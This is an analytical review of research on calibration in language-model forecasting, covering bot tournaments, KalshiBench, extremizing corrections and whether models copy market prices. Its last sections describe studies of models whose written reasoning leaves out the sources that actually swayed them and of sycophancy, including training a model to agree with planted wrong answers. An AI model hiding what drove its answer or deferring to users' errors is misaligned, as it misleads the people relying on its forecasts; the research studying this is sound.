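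Metaculus runs tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to forecast. From July to September 2024, 55 bots competed, and ten professional forecasters answered some of the same questions. On 113 shared questions, the median forecast of nine top bots was less accurate than the professionals' median. Metaculus noted that the professionals would give probabilities below 2% or above 90%, while the bots stayed closer to 50%. No entrant is known to have used a base model, so the tournament results can't establish whether tuning caused this difference.

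Metaculus found that the bots' forecasts were generally too high, including those above 50%, which suggests that the bots were not simply hedging. Events to which the bots gave a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time. On the five questions where the bots did worst relative to the professionals, they gave chances between 70% and 75%, and none of the five events happened.

Underconfidence and a lean toward "yes" need different corrections. Extremizing by a factor of about 2.2, which corrects underconfidence, would turn the 29% into 12% and 70% into 87%. Subtracting about 1.1 from the log odds, which corrects a lean toward "yes", would also turn 29% into 12%, but it would turn 70% into 44%. If the bots leaned toward "yes", extremizing would have made their worst forecasts worse. Metaculus later described these bots as underconfident, but that fits only their forecasts below 50%.

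The comparison with professionals has a more basic weakness, which is that a middling forecast may accurately reflect poor information. If a third of all questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who knows nothing else should say 33% every time, and one who knows a little more should usually stay fairly close to that. Professionals who know more should give more extreme forecasts even if nobody is hedging. Detecting hedging requires comparing the bots' forecasts with outcomes.

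The next tournament, from October to December 2024, allowed a better test. Metaculus compared the strongest entrant, a bot called pgodzinai built by software engineer Phil Godzin, with the professionals on 96 questions. The lowest fifth of the bot's forecasts averaged 7% and the highest fifth averaged 76%, while the professionals' averages were 2% and 87%. The professionals' forecasts were again more extreme, but this time both the bot and the professionals were well calibrated.

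The professionals were better at telling the two outcomes apart. Their average forecast was 44 points higher for events that happened than for events that didn't, compared with 26 points for the bot. For a calibrated forecaster, the variance of the forecasts equals this gap times π(1 − π), where π is the share of questions that resolve "yes". Here about a third did, so the standard deviation should be about 24 points for the bot and 31 for the professionals. If their forecasts were roughly bell-shaped, the averages for the top and bottom fifths imply actual standard deviations of about 25 and 30. The bot's forecasts were therefore about as confident as its information justified.

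With about 20 questions in each fifth, this test could miss moderate hedging. Godzin also adjusted for overconfidence by telling the models in his prompt that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve "yes". His bot made eight forecasts per question, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the rest. These steps should have made the bot more cautious, so its good calibration suggests that the models' own forecasts may have been too bold.

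Poor information can also make a forecast too extreme. One question was whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024. The professionals knew that it was worth $3.6 trillion and put the probability at 72%. The bot had the wrong figure, $1.2 trillion, and put it at 3%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot's error gave it a better score than the professionals.

### KalshiBench and a confusing question

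A widely repeated result suggests severe overconfidence instead. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test built from questions on Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events. In December 2025, Nel reported results for five models on 300 questions that had resolved since October 1. The models received each question and its description but no news. Nel judged all five overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) ranging from 0.12 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

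GPT-5.2's Brier score was 0.433, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time. Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) gives the same conclusion about models on prediction markets.

But the prompt was ambiguous. It required a "yes" or "no" answer, followed by a number for "your confidence that the answer is 'yes'". A model that answered "no" with 90% confidence could easily take "the answer" to mean its own answer and write 90. The next instruction was that the model should be correct about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident, which also sounds like confidence in its own answer.

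GPT-5.2 clearly seems to have taken the number to mean confidence in its own answer. It answered "no" to 231 questions but gave only one number below 50%. If its numbers had meant the chance of "yes", those numbers would have contradicted its answers about 230 times, yet 65% of its answers were right. Nel's scoring treated every number as the chance of "yes", so a "no" with 95% confidence counted as a 95% forecast that the event would happen. The reliability table confirms this, because its "accuracy" figures for GPT-5.2 add up to 121 correct forecasts, exactly the number of questions that resolved "yes", while the model answered 196 questions correctly.

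Three of the other models show a milder version of the same mismatch:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 74% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 74% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80% | 65% |

The last two columns are useful under either reading of the prompt, because average confidence there is measured from the farther end of the scale, so 10% and 90% both count as 90% confidence. Every model was still more confident than it was accurate, by about 5 points for Opus 4.5 and 16 for Qwen, but the gap for GPT-5.2 was much smaller than Nel reported. When GPT-5.2 gave a number above 90%, its answer was wrong about 28% of the time, whereas Nel's reliability table implies 66%.

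A rough rescoring from Nel's tables puts GPT-5.2's Brier score near 0.25. That is still no better than the 0.24 from always stating the 40% base rate, but it is no longer far worse. This removes most of the support for the claim about reasoning, which relied on GPT-5.2 having by far the worst calibration. The three models that Nel lists as using extra reasoning still have larger gaps between confidence and accuracy than the other two. But they come from different companies and differ in many other ways, and Nel did not test any model both with and without reasoning.

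Claude Opus 4.5 mostly used the number as Nel intended, so its reliability table is the most informative part of the study. With neighboring bins combined, it looks like this:

| Opus 4.5's forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20% to 40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40% to 60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60% to 80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80% or above | 36 | 91% | 69% |

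Opus's forecasts were too extreme at both ends. Fitting a calibration slope to Nel's original ten bins gives about 0.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.65. A model that understated its confidence would have a slope above 1. The true slope for Opus is probably somewhat higher than 0.5, because on some questions it may have given its confidence in "no" instead of the probability of the event. It gave 14 more "no" answers than numbers below 50%, and 12 of those 14 answers were right. But this would mainly affect the high-probability bins, and the events Opus put below 20% still happened almost twice as often as it predicted.

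### Predicting its own success

A model was much more overconfident when it predicted what it could do itself. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Geometric analysis uses differential equations to study curved spaces. In August 2026 the model estimated its chance of settling each conjecture, then spent almost three weeks working on them with access to the web, computation and parallel copies of itself.

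Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or their statements were faulty. On the remaining 87, the model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine (10.3%), and its Brier score was 0.351.

The model's stated probabilities were still useful for deciding which problems to try first when computing time was limited. A randomly chosen problem that it solved had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.714). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above, but only 5 of the other 70.

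The model solved about 5% of the 42 problems it rated between 50% and 59%, and 18% of the 17 it rated between 70% and 79%. Compression can't explain the forecasts in the 70s, because it moves a forecast toward 50% and never past it, although the forecasts in the 50s alone look much too close to 50%. A constant shift fits better. Subtracting 2.6 from the log odds turns the model's average forecasts of 53%, 72% and 83% into about 8%, 16% and 26%, while the observed success rates were 5%, 18% and 38%. This is the same kind of error as the lean toward "yes" in the 2024 tournament, but much larger.

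Part of the shift may come from the design. People who choose the problems they feel surest of solving tend to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated, so they will solve fewer than they expect even if their estimates are right on average across all problems. The model was also asked for 100 conjectures with at least a 50% chance. If it could not find that many, it had to inflate some probabilities or refuse part of the request.

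Predicting one's own success also differs from predicting world events. The outcome depends on the model's skill and effort, and the model had no crowd forecast or obvious base rate to consult. A model could easily be too optimistic about its proofs while still being too cautious about elections.

### Wording, news and question type

The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving them summaries of news articles. When Lu told the models to forecast as superforecasters and asked directly for a probability, they were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated as likely. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to about 70%, but events it rated above that happened much less often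 than it predicted. The models were fairly well calibrated on events they rated below 10%.

Lu also asked the models to write a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. Given the same articles, two versions of Claude Sonnet now erred in the other direction, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Their tuning had not changed, so it can't simply have added a fixed amount of hedging to whatever they write. Some of the effect may come from Lu averaging five forecasts per question. If three scripts present one outcome as nearly certain and two present the other that way, the mean will be near 50% even though no single forecast is.

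Lu's questions came from the same two quarters in which Metaculus found that professionals made more extreme forecasts than bots. The two results are compatible. If models lean toward "yes", they will be overconfident about events they rate as likely, but their forecasts for unlikely events may still be less extreme than those of professionals who say 2%.

Metaculus created many tournament questions by splitting multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions, one for each option. In the July to September tournament, bots' probabilities for such a set often added up to more than 150%. Hedging could cause this, as in the multiple-choice tests of base and tuned models, but so could a lean toward "yes". Godzin's bot asked the models to forecast related questions together, which he thought was an important reason for its success. A researcher who asks only isolated questions may therefore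 find hedging that disappears when the model sees all the options at once.

News should affect how confident a forecaster can reasonably be. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without news or a background description. About half resolved after June 2025. On those, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.216.

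Li and colleagues split Opus's score into miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty. Miscalibration was 0.012, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between forecasts and observed frequencies. Resolution was 0.034 against an uncertainty of 0.215, so Opus's forecasts accounted for only about 16% of the variation in outcomes. Li and colleagues describe the Claude models' forecasts as hedged, partly because the models made similar errors. But a forecaster with so little information should stay close to the base rate, and the paper does not report whether the miscalibration came from too much confidence or too little.

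Some topics are also harder than others for a model to forecast without news. The Claude models' Brier scores ranged from 0.123 to 0.166 on weather questions, and from 0.195 to 0.208 on sports. A study of mostly sports questions should therefore contain more mid-range forecasts than one about the weather, even if the model's forecasts accurately reflect its evidence on both.

### Newer models

In the Polymarket study, newer versions did not forecast better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score was 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1's, and the two versions of Claude Sonnet scored about the same. The newer models may even have had an advantage, because their training data ran past the study's cutoff of June 2025 and could have included some of the answers. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four current models made similar predictions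 for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration, so even models of the same generation can need different corrections.

Forecasting systems with access to news have improved quickly. Metaculus compares its bot team with its professional team using a logarithmic score. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by 20 points. In the tournament from January to April 2026, they trailed by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions, a difference that could easily be chance. The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and slightly ahead on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns against concluding much from such small samples.

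These scores partly reflect what the bots' makers told the models to do. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their prompt, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Since a question usually resolves "no" if the status quo holds, this counteracts a lean toward "yes" and can move a forecast from 30% to 10% without any change in the model's training.

Bot makers seem to worry more about forecasts that are too bold than about ones that are too cautious. Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 38% of the prize-winning bots in the fall of 2025 set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts. Among the winners, using these limits had a correlation of 0.48 with higher scores. The review suggests that one confident mistake, caused by misreading a question or relying on an out-of-date article, for example, can erase a season's gains. Makers who set limits may also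 have been more careful in other ways, but the result would be surprising if the bots' main problem were underconfidence.

The best overall scores also limit how much the models can be hedging. ForecastBench continually compares models with superforecasters on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model scored 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported the latest results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

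Alur and colleagues give an example of hedging in which an event with an 85% chance gets a forecast of 60%. That error adds 0.0625 to the expected Brier score. If a model hedged that much on every question and still scored about 0.08, it would have scored below 0.02 without hedging, which is almost perfect. Hedging that much could be common among the leading entries only if their makers corrected it afterwards, as Alur and colleagues do. Smaller amounts are much harder to rule out, since a 5-point error on every question adds only 0.0025.

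## Recalibration tests: does pushing model forecasts outward improve them?

If a model understates its confidence, moving its forecasts away from 50% (extremizing them) should make them more accurate. Researchers can test this without knowing anything about the model's training. They take forecasts on questions with known outcomes, extremize them by a chosen factor, and compare the scores before and after. The test needs questions whose outcomes nobody used to choose the factor.

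The scoring rule must also be proper. If forecasts were scored by their absolute gap from the outcome, extremizing would improve even a perfect forecaster's expected score. For an event with a 70% chance and a forecast of q, the expected gap is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when q is 100%.

Under the Brier score, replacing one forecast with another helps only if events happen at a rate closer to the new forecast, so the break-even point is halfway between the two. For a factor of √3, or about 1.73, the break-even points are:

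| Original forecast | After extremizing by √3 | Score improves if events happen more than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% of the time |
| 70% | 81% | 76% of the time |
| 80% | 92% | 86% of the time |
| 90% | 98% | 94% of the time |

A better score is therefore good evidence that the forecasts were too close to 50%, but a worse score doesn't rule this out, because the adjustment may have been too large. If events given 70% happen 74% of the time, the forecasts are slightly too close to 50%, yet extremizing by √3 still worsens the score. Neither result identifies the cause of any miscalibration.

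### The AIA Forecaster's correction

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster is the best-known success of this test. It runs o3 ten times on each question, and each run searches the news independently, using what it finds to choose its next search. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among the runs and searches for facts that would settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of the ten only if it reports high confidence in the change. The system then extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%.

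Alur and colleagues took the factor of √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory instead of fitting it to the outcomes. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the correction lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 for the plain average to 0.1076, an improvement of 5.6%.

Extremizing alone may have contributed slightly less than that. The paper also gives the complete system's score as 0.1076, and the supervisor's revisions alone lowered the score to 0.1125. If the 0.1076 includes those revisions, extremizing improved the score by 0.0049 rather than 0.0064.

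Fitting the correction to the same benchmark, with each question left out in turn, gave a score of 0.1071, hardly better than the fixed factor. Fitting it to the older questions that Halawi and colleagues had collected gave 0.1104, so the correction kept only about half of its benefit when it was learned from a different set of questions.

Forecasts between 60% and 80% improved the most, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Gains on both sides of 50% suggest that the forecasts were compressed toward the middle, since correcting a simple lean toward "yes" would have meant lowering those in the upper group. Alur and colleagues also tried to reduce the hedging by changing the prompt, with little success.

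The correction is much smaller than the one implied by the paper's example of hedging, in which an event with an 85% chance gets a forecast of 60%. A 60% forecast means odds of 1.5 to 1, and raising these to the power √3 gives about 2 to 1, or 67%. Getting from 60% to 85% would take an exponent of about 4.3, which would also turn 70% into 97%. If √3 is the right exponent, an event with an 85% chance typically gets a forecast of 73%, which is 12 points too low rather than 25.

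### Does the gain point to preference tuning?

Alur and colleagues call RLHF the likely cause of the hedging and cite a general survey of the method, but none of their experiments tests this. An appendix compares several "base models", meaning the models that the system runs on, but all of them, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are tuned.

Human forecasts needed a similar correction. About eight superforecasters had answered each of the same questions, and their median forecast scored best with a factor of 1.72. The best factor for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, which turns 60% into 72%. Preference tuning can't explain the correction the superforecasters needed, so at most the difference between the two factors could be specific to the model. Even that difference is weak evidence, because Alur and colleagues found both factors after seeing the outcomes and give no margin of error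 for either. The score also hardly changes in this range. Fitting the correction instead of using √3 improved the score by only 0.0005.

The forecasts were also averages, which tend to be too close to 50% even if the individual forecasts are not, but this explains little of the gain. In the formula for the slope of an average, V / (V − D), D measures how much the forecasts disagree and equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging. A single o3 run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, so D is about 0.004. For calibrated forecasts with the single-run score, V would be between 0.10 and 0.13 if between a third and half of the questions resolved "yes". The slope is then about 1.04, which justifies moving a 60% forecast only about 0.4 points further from 50%, whereas a factor of √3 moves it seven points.

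Comparing the median with the mean leads to the same conclusion. If random errors near 0% and 100% had been pulling the mean inward, the median should have done clearly better, as it did for members of the public who answered the same questions (0.145 compared with 0.159 for their mean). For o3, the two scores were almost identical (0.1138 and 0.1140).

Single runs of o3 were therefore probably too cautious on these questions, which is consistent with the hedging claim. Alur and colleagues could have confirmed this by extremizing single runs, but they report the correction only for combined forecasts.

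Using past questions may have added slightly to the effect. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained information about events after the forecast date. A forecast that relies only partly on such a result will look underconfident. But when they removed every forecast an automated checker had flagged for leaks, the Brier score changed by 0.0002, so leaks can't explain much of the effect.

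### The same factor on GPT-5.1

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a 2026 paper by a team that included Alur, tested the same factor, √3, on a newer model, GPT-5.1 with a news search. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, extremizing worsened the Brier score by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The extremized forecasts were almost certainly single runs, although the paper describes them as ensemble means. Its formula applies the extremizing factor to the first run on each question, and 0.1517 is the score of those first runs. The mean of ten runs scored 0.1417, and the paper gives no extremized score for that mean.

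An extremizing factor can improve the average of a model's runs but make the individual runs less accurate, even if the model hedges. Suppose the evidence warrants 80%, and half of a model's runs give 90% while the other half give 50%. Their mean is 70%, which is too cautious, and extremizing it by a factor of √3 gives 81%, which is nearly right. Extremizing each run instead leaves the 50% forecasts unchanged and moves the 90% forecasts to 98%. The penalty for misreporting, measured as the average squared gap from 80%, then rises from 0.050 to 0.061.

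The improvement from averaging GPT-5.1's runs implies that a single run typically landed about 10 points from the mean for its question, compared with 6 or 7 points for o3. This noise spreads single forecasts out more than the evidence justifies, which can hide hedging in the model's typical answer.

Much else differed between the two tests. The model was newer, the questions came two years later, and the search provider may have been different. The later paper gave its 243 questions from prediction markets and similar sites the same total weight as its 1,344 questions from datasets. Its prompt for GPT-5.1 also included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, and a request for reasons on both sides and a list of key uncertainties. This prompt should have made the forecasts more cautious, and therefore extremizing more useful, so it is unlikely to explain why extremizing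 failed. Nobody has tested the other differences one at a time, so their effects can't be separated.

Multiplying every forecast by the same number below 1, which moves them all toward 0%, improved the Brier score by 1.2%. GPT-5.1 may have leaned toward "yes", as the Metaculus bots did in 2024, or its noisy forecasts may have improved just because they became less spread out. Either would make extremizing less effective.

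The paper reports neither a margin of error for the 1.68% loss nor a best factor. The result is compatible with a best factor of 1.2, which √3 would overshoot badly. It shows only that a correction of √3 failed on single runs of this system, so GPT-5.1 may still hedge mildly.

### Different questions need different corrections

The choice of questions alone can determine whether extremizing helps. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions from nine sources. The system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics.

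No language model produced the DBnomics forecasts, so their underconfidence can't have come from preference tuning, and the contrast doesn't show a model hedging on one subject but not another. Despite the database's name, all of its questions were about temperatures at French weather stations, such as whether Mont-de-Marsan would be warmer on a later date than on the day of the forecast. Because the language model handled seasonal data poorly, Murphy replaced it on these questions with a formula that counts how often past temperatures at that time of year exceeded the threshold. The formula typically counted some 270 readings from about 14 years of records.

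The benchmark's other sources show more clearly why one factor can't suit every question. Some questions ask whether a share price will be higher on a later date. Prices move almost at random, so the best forecast is close to 50%, and Murphy's system did no better than chance. Other questions are nearly settled in advance. None of the 20 questions about a tenfold jump in a country's conflict events or deaths resolved "yes", nor did any of the 20 about new vaccines for particular diseases.

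Suppose a forecaster says 60% on the share-price questions, where the right answer is 50%, and 15% on the nearly settled questions, where it is close to 0%. Extremizing by √3 changes the 60% to 67%, which worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.018 per question, and the 15% to 5%, which improves it by about 0.020. With equal numbers of each type, these changes almost cancel. If the test set has twice as many settled questions as share-price questions, extremizing improves the total score and the forecaster appears to hedge. With the proportions reversed, extremizing worsens the total and the same forecaster appears overconfident.

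The AIA Forecaster's 2024 questions came from the same benchmark and included share prices, bond indexes and world records. Part of its gain may therefore come from the many questions with nearly certain answers. Those questions might also be why the superforecasters needed a factor well above 1, even though extremizing had helped superforecasters little in the earlier tournament.

Murphy corrected the forecasts with one slope for all nine sources and a separate shift for each. A shift can fix a lean toward "yes", but not forecasts that are too extreme or too cautious at both ends. Fixing those for each source would require separate slopes, but the benchmark has only 10 or 20 questions from some sources, too few to estimate all nine slopes.

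In an earlier version of the paper, Murphy compared the two approaches. Without search or other tools, one correction for all sources lowered the system's score by 0.2 points out of 100, while adding separate shifts raised it by 3.5. This agrees with the argument against a single factor, but the score depended on the plain gap between forecast and outcome, which can reward overly extreme forecasts. In the revised version, Murphy warns that the calibration results may be optimistic. He fitted the correction for each forecast on all the others, which could include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

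### An experiment that would isolate tuning

Researchers could test whether tuning causes hedging by comparing the calibration slopes of a model's base and tuned versions. Both versions would need to answer the same questions using the same fixed set of articles for each question. If each version ran its own searches, the tuned one would probably find more information, which could justify more extreme forecasts.

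Both versions should also get the same worked examples, with probabilities that cover the whole scale, because a prompt full of forecasts between 60% and 80% could teach either version to hedge.

The researchers would treat each reply as a separate forecast and fit a calibration slope for each version, with a shift for each source of questions. Using single replies avoids the pull toward 50% that comes from averaging, but tuning usually makes a model's replies less varied, which can distort the comparison. If the base model's replies are noisier, its slope will be lower for that reason alone, and the tuned version will look more cautious by comparison even if its typical answer is the same. To check for this, the researchers would fit a second pair of slopes to the median of many replies. If the tuned version's slope is higher for single replies but not for medians, tuning has reduced the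 noise rather than added hedging.

If the medians have a slope of 1 before tuning and 1.7 after it, tuning caused the hedging. If both slopes are 1.7, the hedging was there before tuning or comes from the choice of questions.

The test would need many questions. If a calibrated forecaster gives only forecasts of 70% and 30%, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.26 with 100 questions and 0.08 with 1,000. A hundred questions could not reliably distinguish a slope of 1.3 from 1. Comparing two slopes is harder, although asking both versions the same questions helps.

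Researchers should run the experiment once with the model giving its probability immediately and once with it reasoning first. In its trace about the swimming record, o3 lowered its probability from 98% to 97% at the end of a written argument. If tuning raises the slope only when the model reasons first, the hedging comes from the tuned model's reasoning rather than from how it converts evidence into a number.

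To show which stage of post-training was responsible, the developer would have to save a copy of the model after instruction tuning, another after preference tuning and a third after training on checkable answers. If the claim about RLHF is correct, the slope should rise between the first copy and the second.

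## Evidence on consensus: do models repeat the crowd or report their own evidence?

A model can produce well-calibrated forecasts by copying the consensus. If events that a betting market prices at 70% happen 70% of the time, a model that copies the price will be just as well calibrated, even if it has no other information about the events. A calibration slope can't distinguish copied forecasts from forecasts based on the model's own evidence. Researchers can test for the difference by combining the model's forecasts with the consensus and checking whether the result is more accurate than the consensus alone.

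Suppose we average a market price and a model's forecast, giving the forecast a weight of w and the price a weight of 1 − w. Let A be the price's Brier score, B the forecast's Brier score and C the average product of their errors, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome. The combination's Brier score is

(1 − w)²A + 2w(1 − w)C + w²B,

which is lowest when

w = (A − C) / (A + B − 2C).

If the model copies the market price with some random variation, that variation is unrelated to the price's errors. C then equals A, and the best weight for the model is zero, however well calibrated it is.

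### Combining forecasts with market prices

Alur and colleagues ran this test on their AIA Forecaster, a system that searches the news and combines ten runs of o3. They asked it 322 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology, each as of five different dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. They blocked the largest prediction-market websites so that the system could not look up the market price.

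The market price had a Brier score of 0.111 and the system 0.126. The best combination, with a weight of 0.67 on the price and 0.33 on the system, scored 0.106. So the system was less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the price still improved on the price alone. Under the formula, these numbers imply that the system's forecasts typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. Alur and colleagues measured the difference directly on other markets that were still open and found it was about 23 points, much larger than it would have been if the system had copied the market.

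The system therefore probably had some information that the price did not reflect, but there are other possible explanations. If the prices were too extreme, averaging them with almost any milder forecast would have improved accuracy. Recalibrating the prices before combining them would rule this out. A search result that leaked the outcome would also look like independent information. Live markets avoid leaks, and on 64 of them the system scored 0.100 and the price 0.111, but that difference could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the system's weight, 0.12 to 0.47, may also be too narrow, since the five forecasts on each question share one outcome.

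The test also covers only borrowing from the market price. A system that repeated the average opinion of newspaper columnists could still add information to that price if traders had ignored the columnists.

When Alur and colleagues gave the system the market price, it used the price without just repeating it. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, its score improved from 0.085 to 0.075 (lower is better), while the price alone scored 0.096. An earlier system, the best overall on that benchmark, had scored 0.109 with the price in its prompt, which is worse than if it had repeated the price.

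*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) examined when models' disagreement with the market is useful. Ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, again without seeing the price. The size of the models' errors correlated only weakly with the size of the market's (0.19 to 0.41). Just after the markets opened, four models with web search beat the price, and Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's. Just before closing, every model did much worse than the price, which in many markets reflected months of trading by then.

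Claude differed from the market price by more than 20 points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. It won 81% of the 68 disagreements where the price was between 40% and 60%, but only 20% of the 81 where the price was below 10% or above 90%. If winning means coming closer to the outcome, and the prices were correct, Claude would have won only about half of the first group and fewer than 10% of the second. Claude may therefore have had some useful information even in the second group, but moved much too far from the price because of it. Both groups are small, and some of the forecasts come from the same markets.

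Other studies suggest that models aren't simply copying markets. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), combining a model's forecast with the market price improved predictions of which words executives would say on earnings calls. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of many models had about twice the market's Brier score, even when both had the same cutoff date. If the models had copied the market, their average forecast would have had the same score.

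### Four models and a bookmaker

The closest match between models and a market comes from *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. All four rated the same result most likely in 92% of matches. Their probabilities of a win for the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with those implied by bookmakers' odds.

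None of the models forecast more accurately than the betting odds. The squared error, summed over the three possible results, was 0.469 for the market and between 0.471 and 0.483 for the models. Giving each result a one-third probability would have scored 0.667. The gap between the market and the best model is too small to mean much over 104 matches.

Some of this agreement with the market probably came from copying the odds, which the models could read. Claude cited them in every forecast and GPT-5.5 in 92%. But Gemini cited them in only 12%, reasoned mostly about the teams' attack, defense and form, and still ended up close to the market. Bookmakers use the same public facts, so a competent forecaster who never saw the odds should often agree with them. In all eight matches where the models' picks differed, the market was close to even.

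The models' bets give some evidence about whether their disagreements with the odds were useful. Each model could bet up to $100 of virtual money per match. Three of the models lost money on bets against the market's favorite. Grok profited from such bets but placed only five. Combining each model's probabilities with the odds, as Alur and colleagues did, would have been a better test.

The World Cup results also show how copying the market's odds can look like hedging. All four models were underconfident, since their top picks won more often than they predicted. The market was underconfident too, as favorites with a market probability of about 62% won 78% of the time. A model that copied those odds would have had a calibration slope above 1 even if preference tuning had never affected its confidence.

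### What the written reasoning leaves out

Gemini may have relied on the odds without mentioning them. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its sources, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) found with Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Its developers trained it specifically for forecasting, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It reads news articles, answers a question such as where a court hearing will take place, and gives the probability that its answer is right.

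Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt. This changed the stated probability by more than 5 points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460, the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with the same prompt. When they added a made-up article instead, it swayed the model on about 84% of questions, and the model nearly always cited it.

They also trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether its answer is right. On the test questions, the best probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The model was badly overconfident in the upper half of the scale. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time.

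This model stated more confidence than the probe of its internal signal indicated, which is the opposite of hedging. Its specialized training also makes it a poor guide to what ordinary preference tuning does.

The probe's advantage also may not mean that the model had information its stated confidence left out. Sarfati and colleagues had trained the probe on questions with known answers, so it had learned how often the model was right, but they compared it with the model's unadjusted stated confidence. The two were equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the curve of about 0.76, so a formula that lowered the model's high numbers might have worked as well as the probe. In a test on maths problems, rescaled stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe for one of two models.

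The evidence for lost information is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model from Zhipu AI. Its probe had an area under the curve of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence. Rescaling could not raise the lower figure because it keeps forecasts in the same order.

In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family as the forecasting model answer without writing out its reasoning. On 67% of questions, its answer matched the one it gave most often with reasoning. Its confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions and no general shift up or down. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

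So writing out the reasoning did not make this model hedge more, though it seemed to have that effect on o3 when it lowered its forecast about the swimming record. But the model did not necessarily borrow its early answer from others, because it had already read the articles. Its smaller version answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't.

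### Consensus in the prompt

Sometimes the person using a model supplies the consensus. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) compared models' forecasts of company earnings with those of professional analysts. On average, the models' forecasts fell near the middle of the analysts', but only 41% were within the analysts' range. Anchoring the models on the analysts' consensus raised that share to 60% but made the forecasts less accurate. This is substitution in the harmful sense, because more conventional forecasts replaced more accurate ones.

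Models can defer to a single user as well as to a crowd. They often agree with users even when the users are wrong, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. Reward models could encourage it if raters prefer answers that agree with them. A deferential model can still look well calibrated if it copies a well-calibrated user, just as it can by copying a well-calibrated market. *PARROT* (2025) cites earlier research by Sicilia and colleagues in which mirroring users sometimes improved apparent calibration.

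In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training a model to defer would damage its calibration. Sahoo rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, penalized it for contradicting them, and gave it a small reward for hedging and a larger one for sounding certain. After 750 training steps, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

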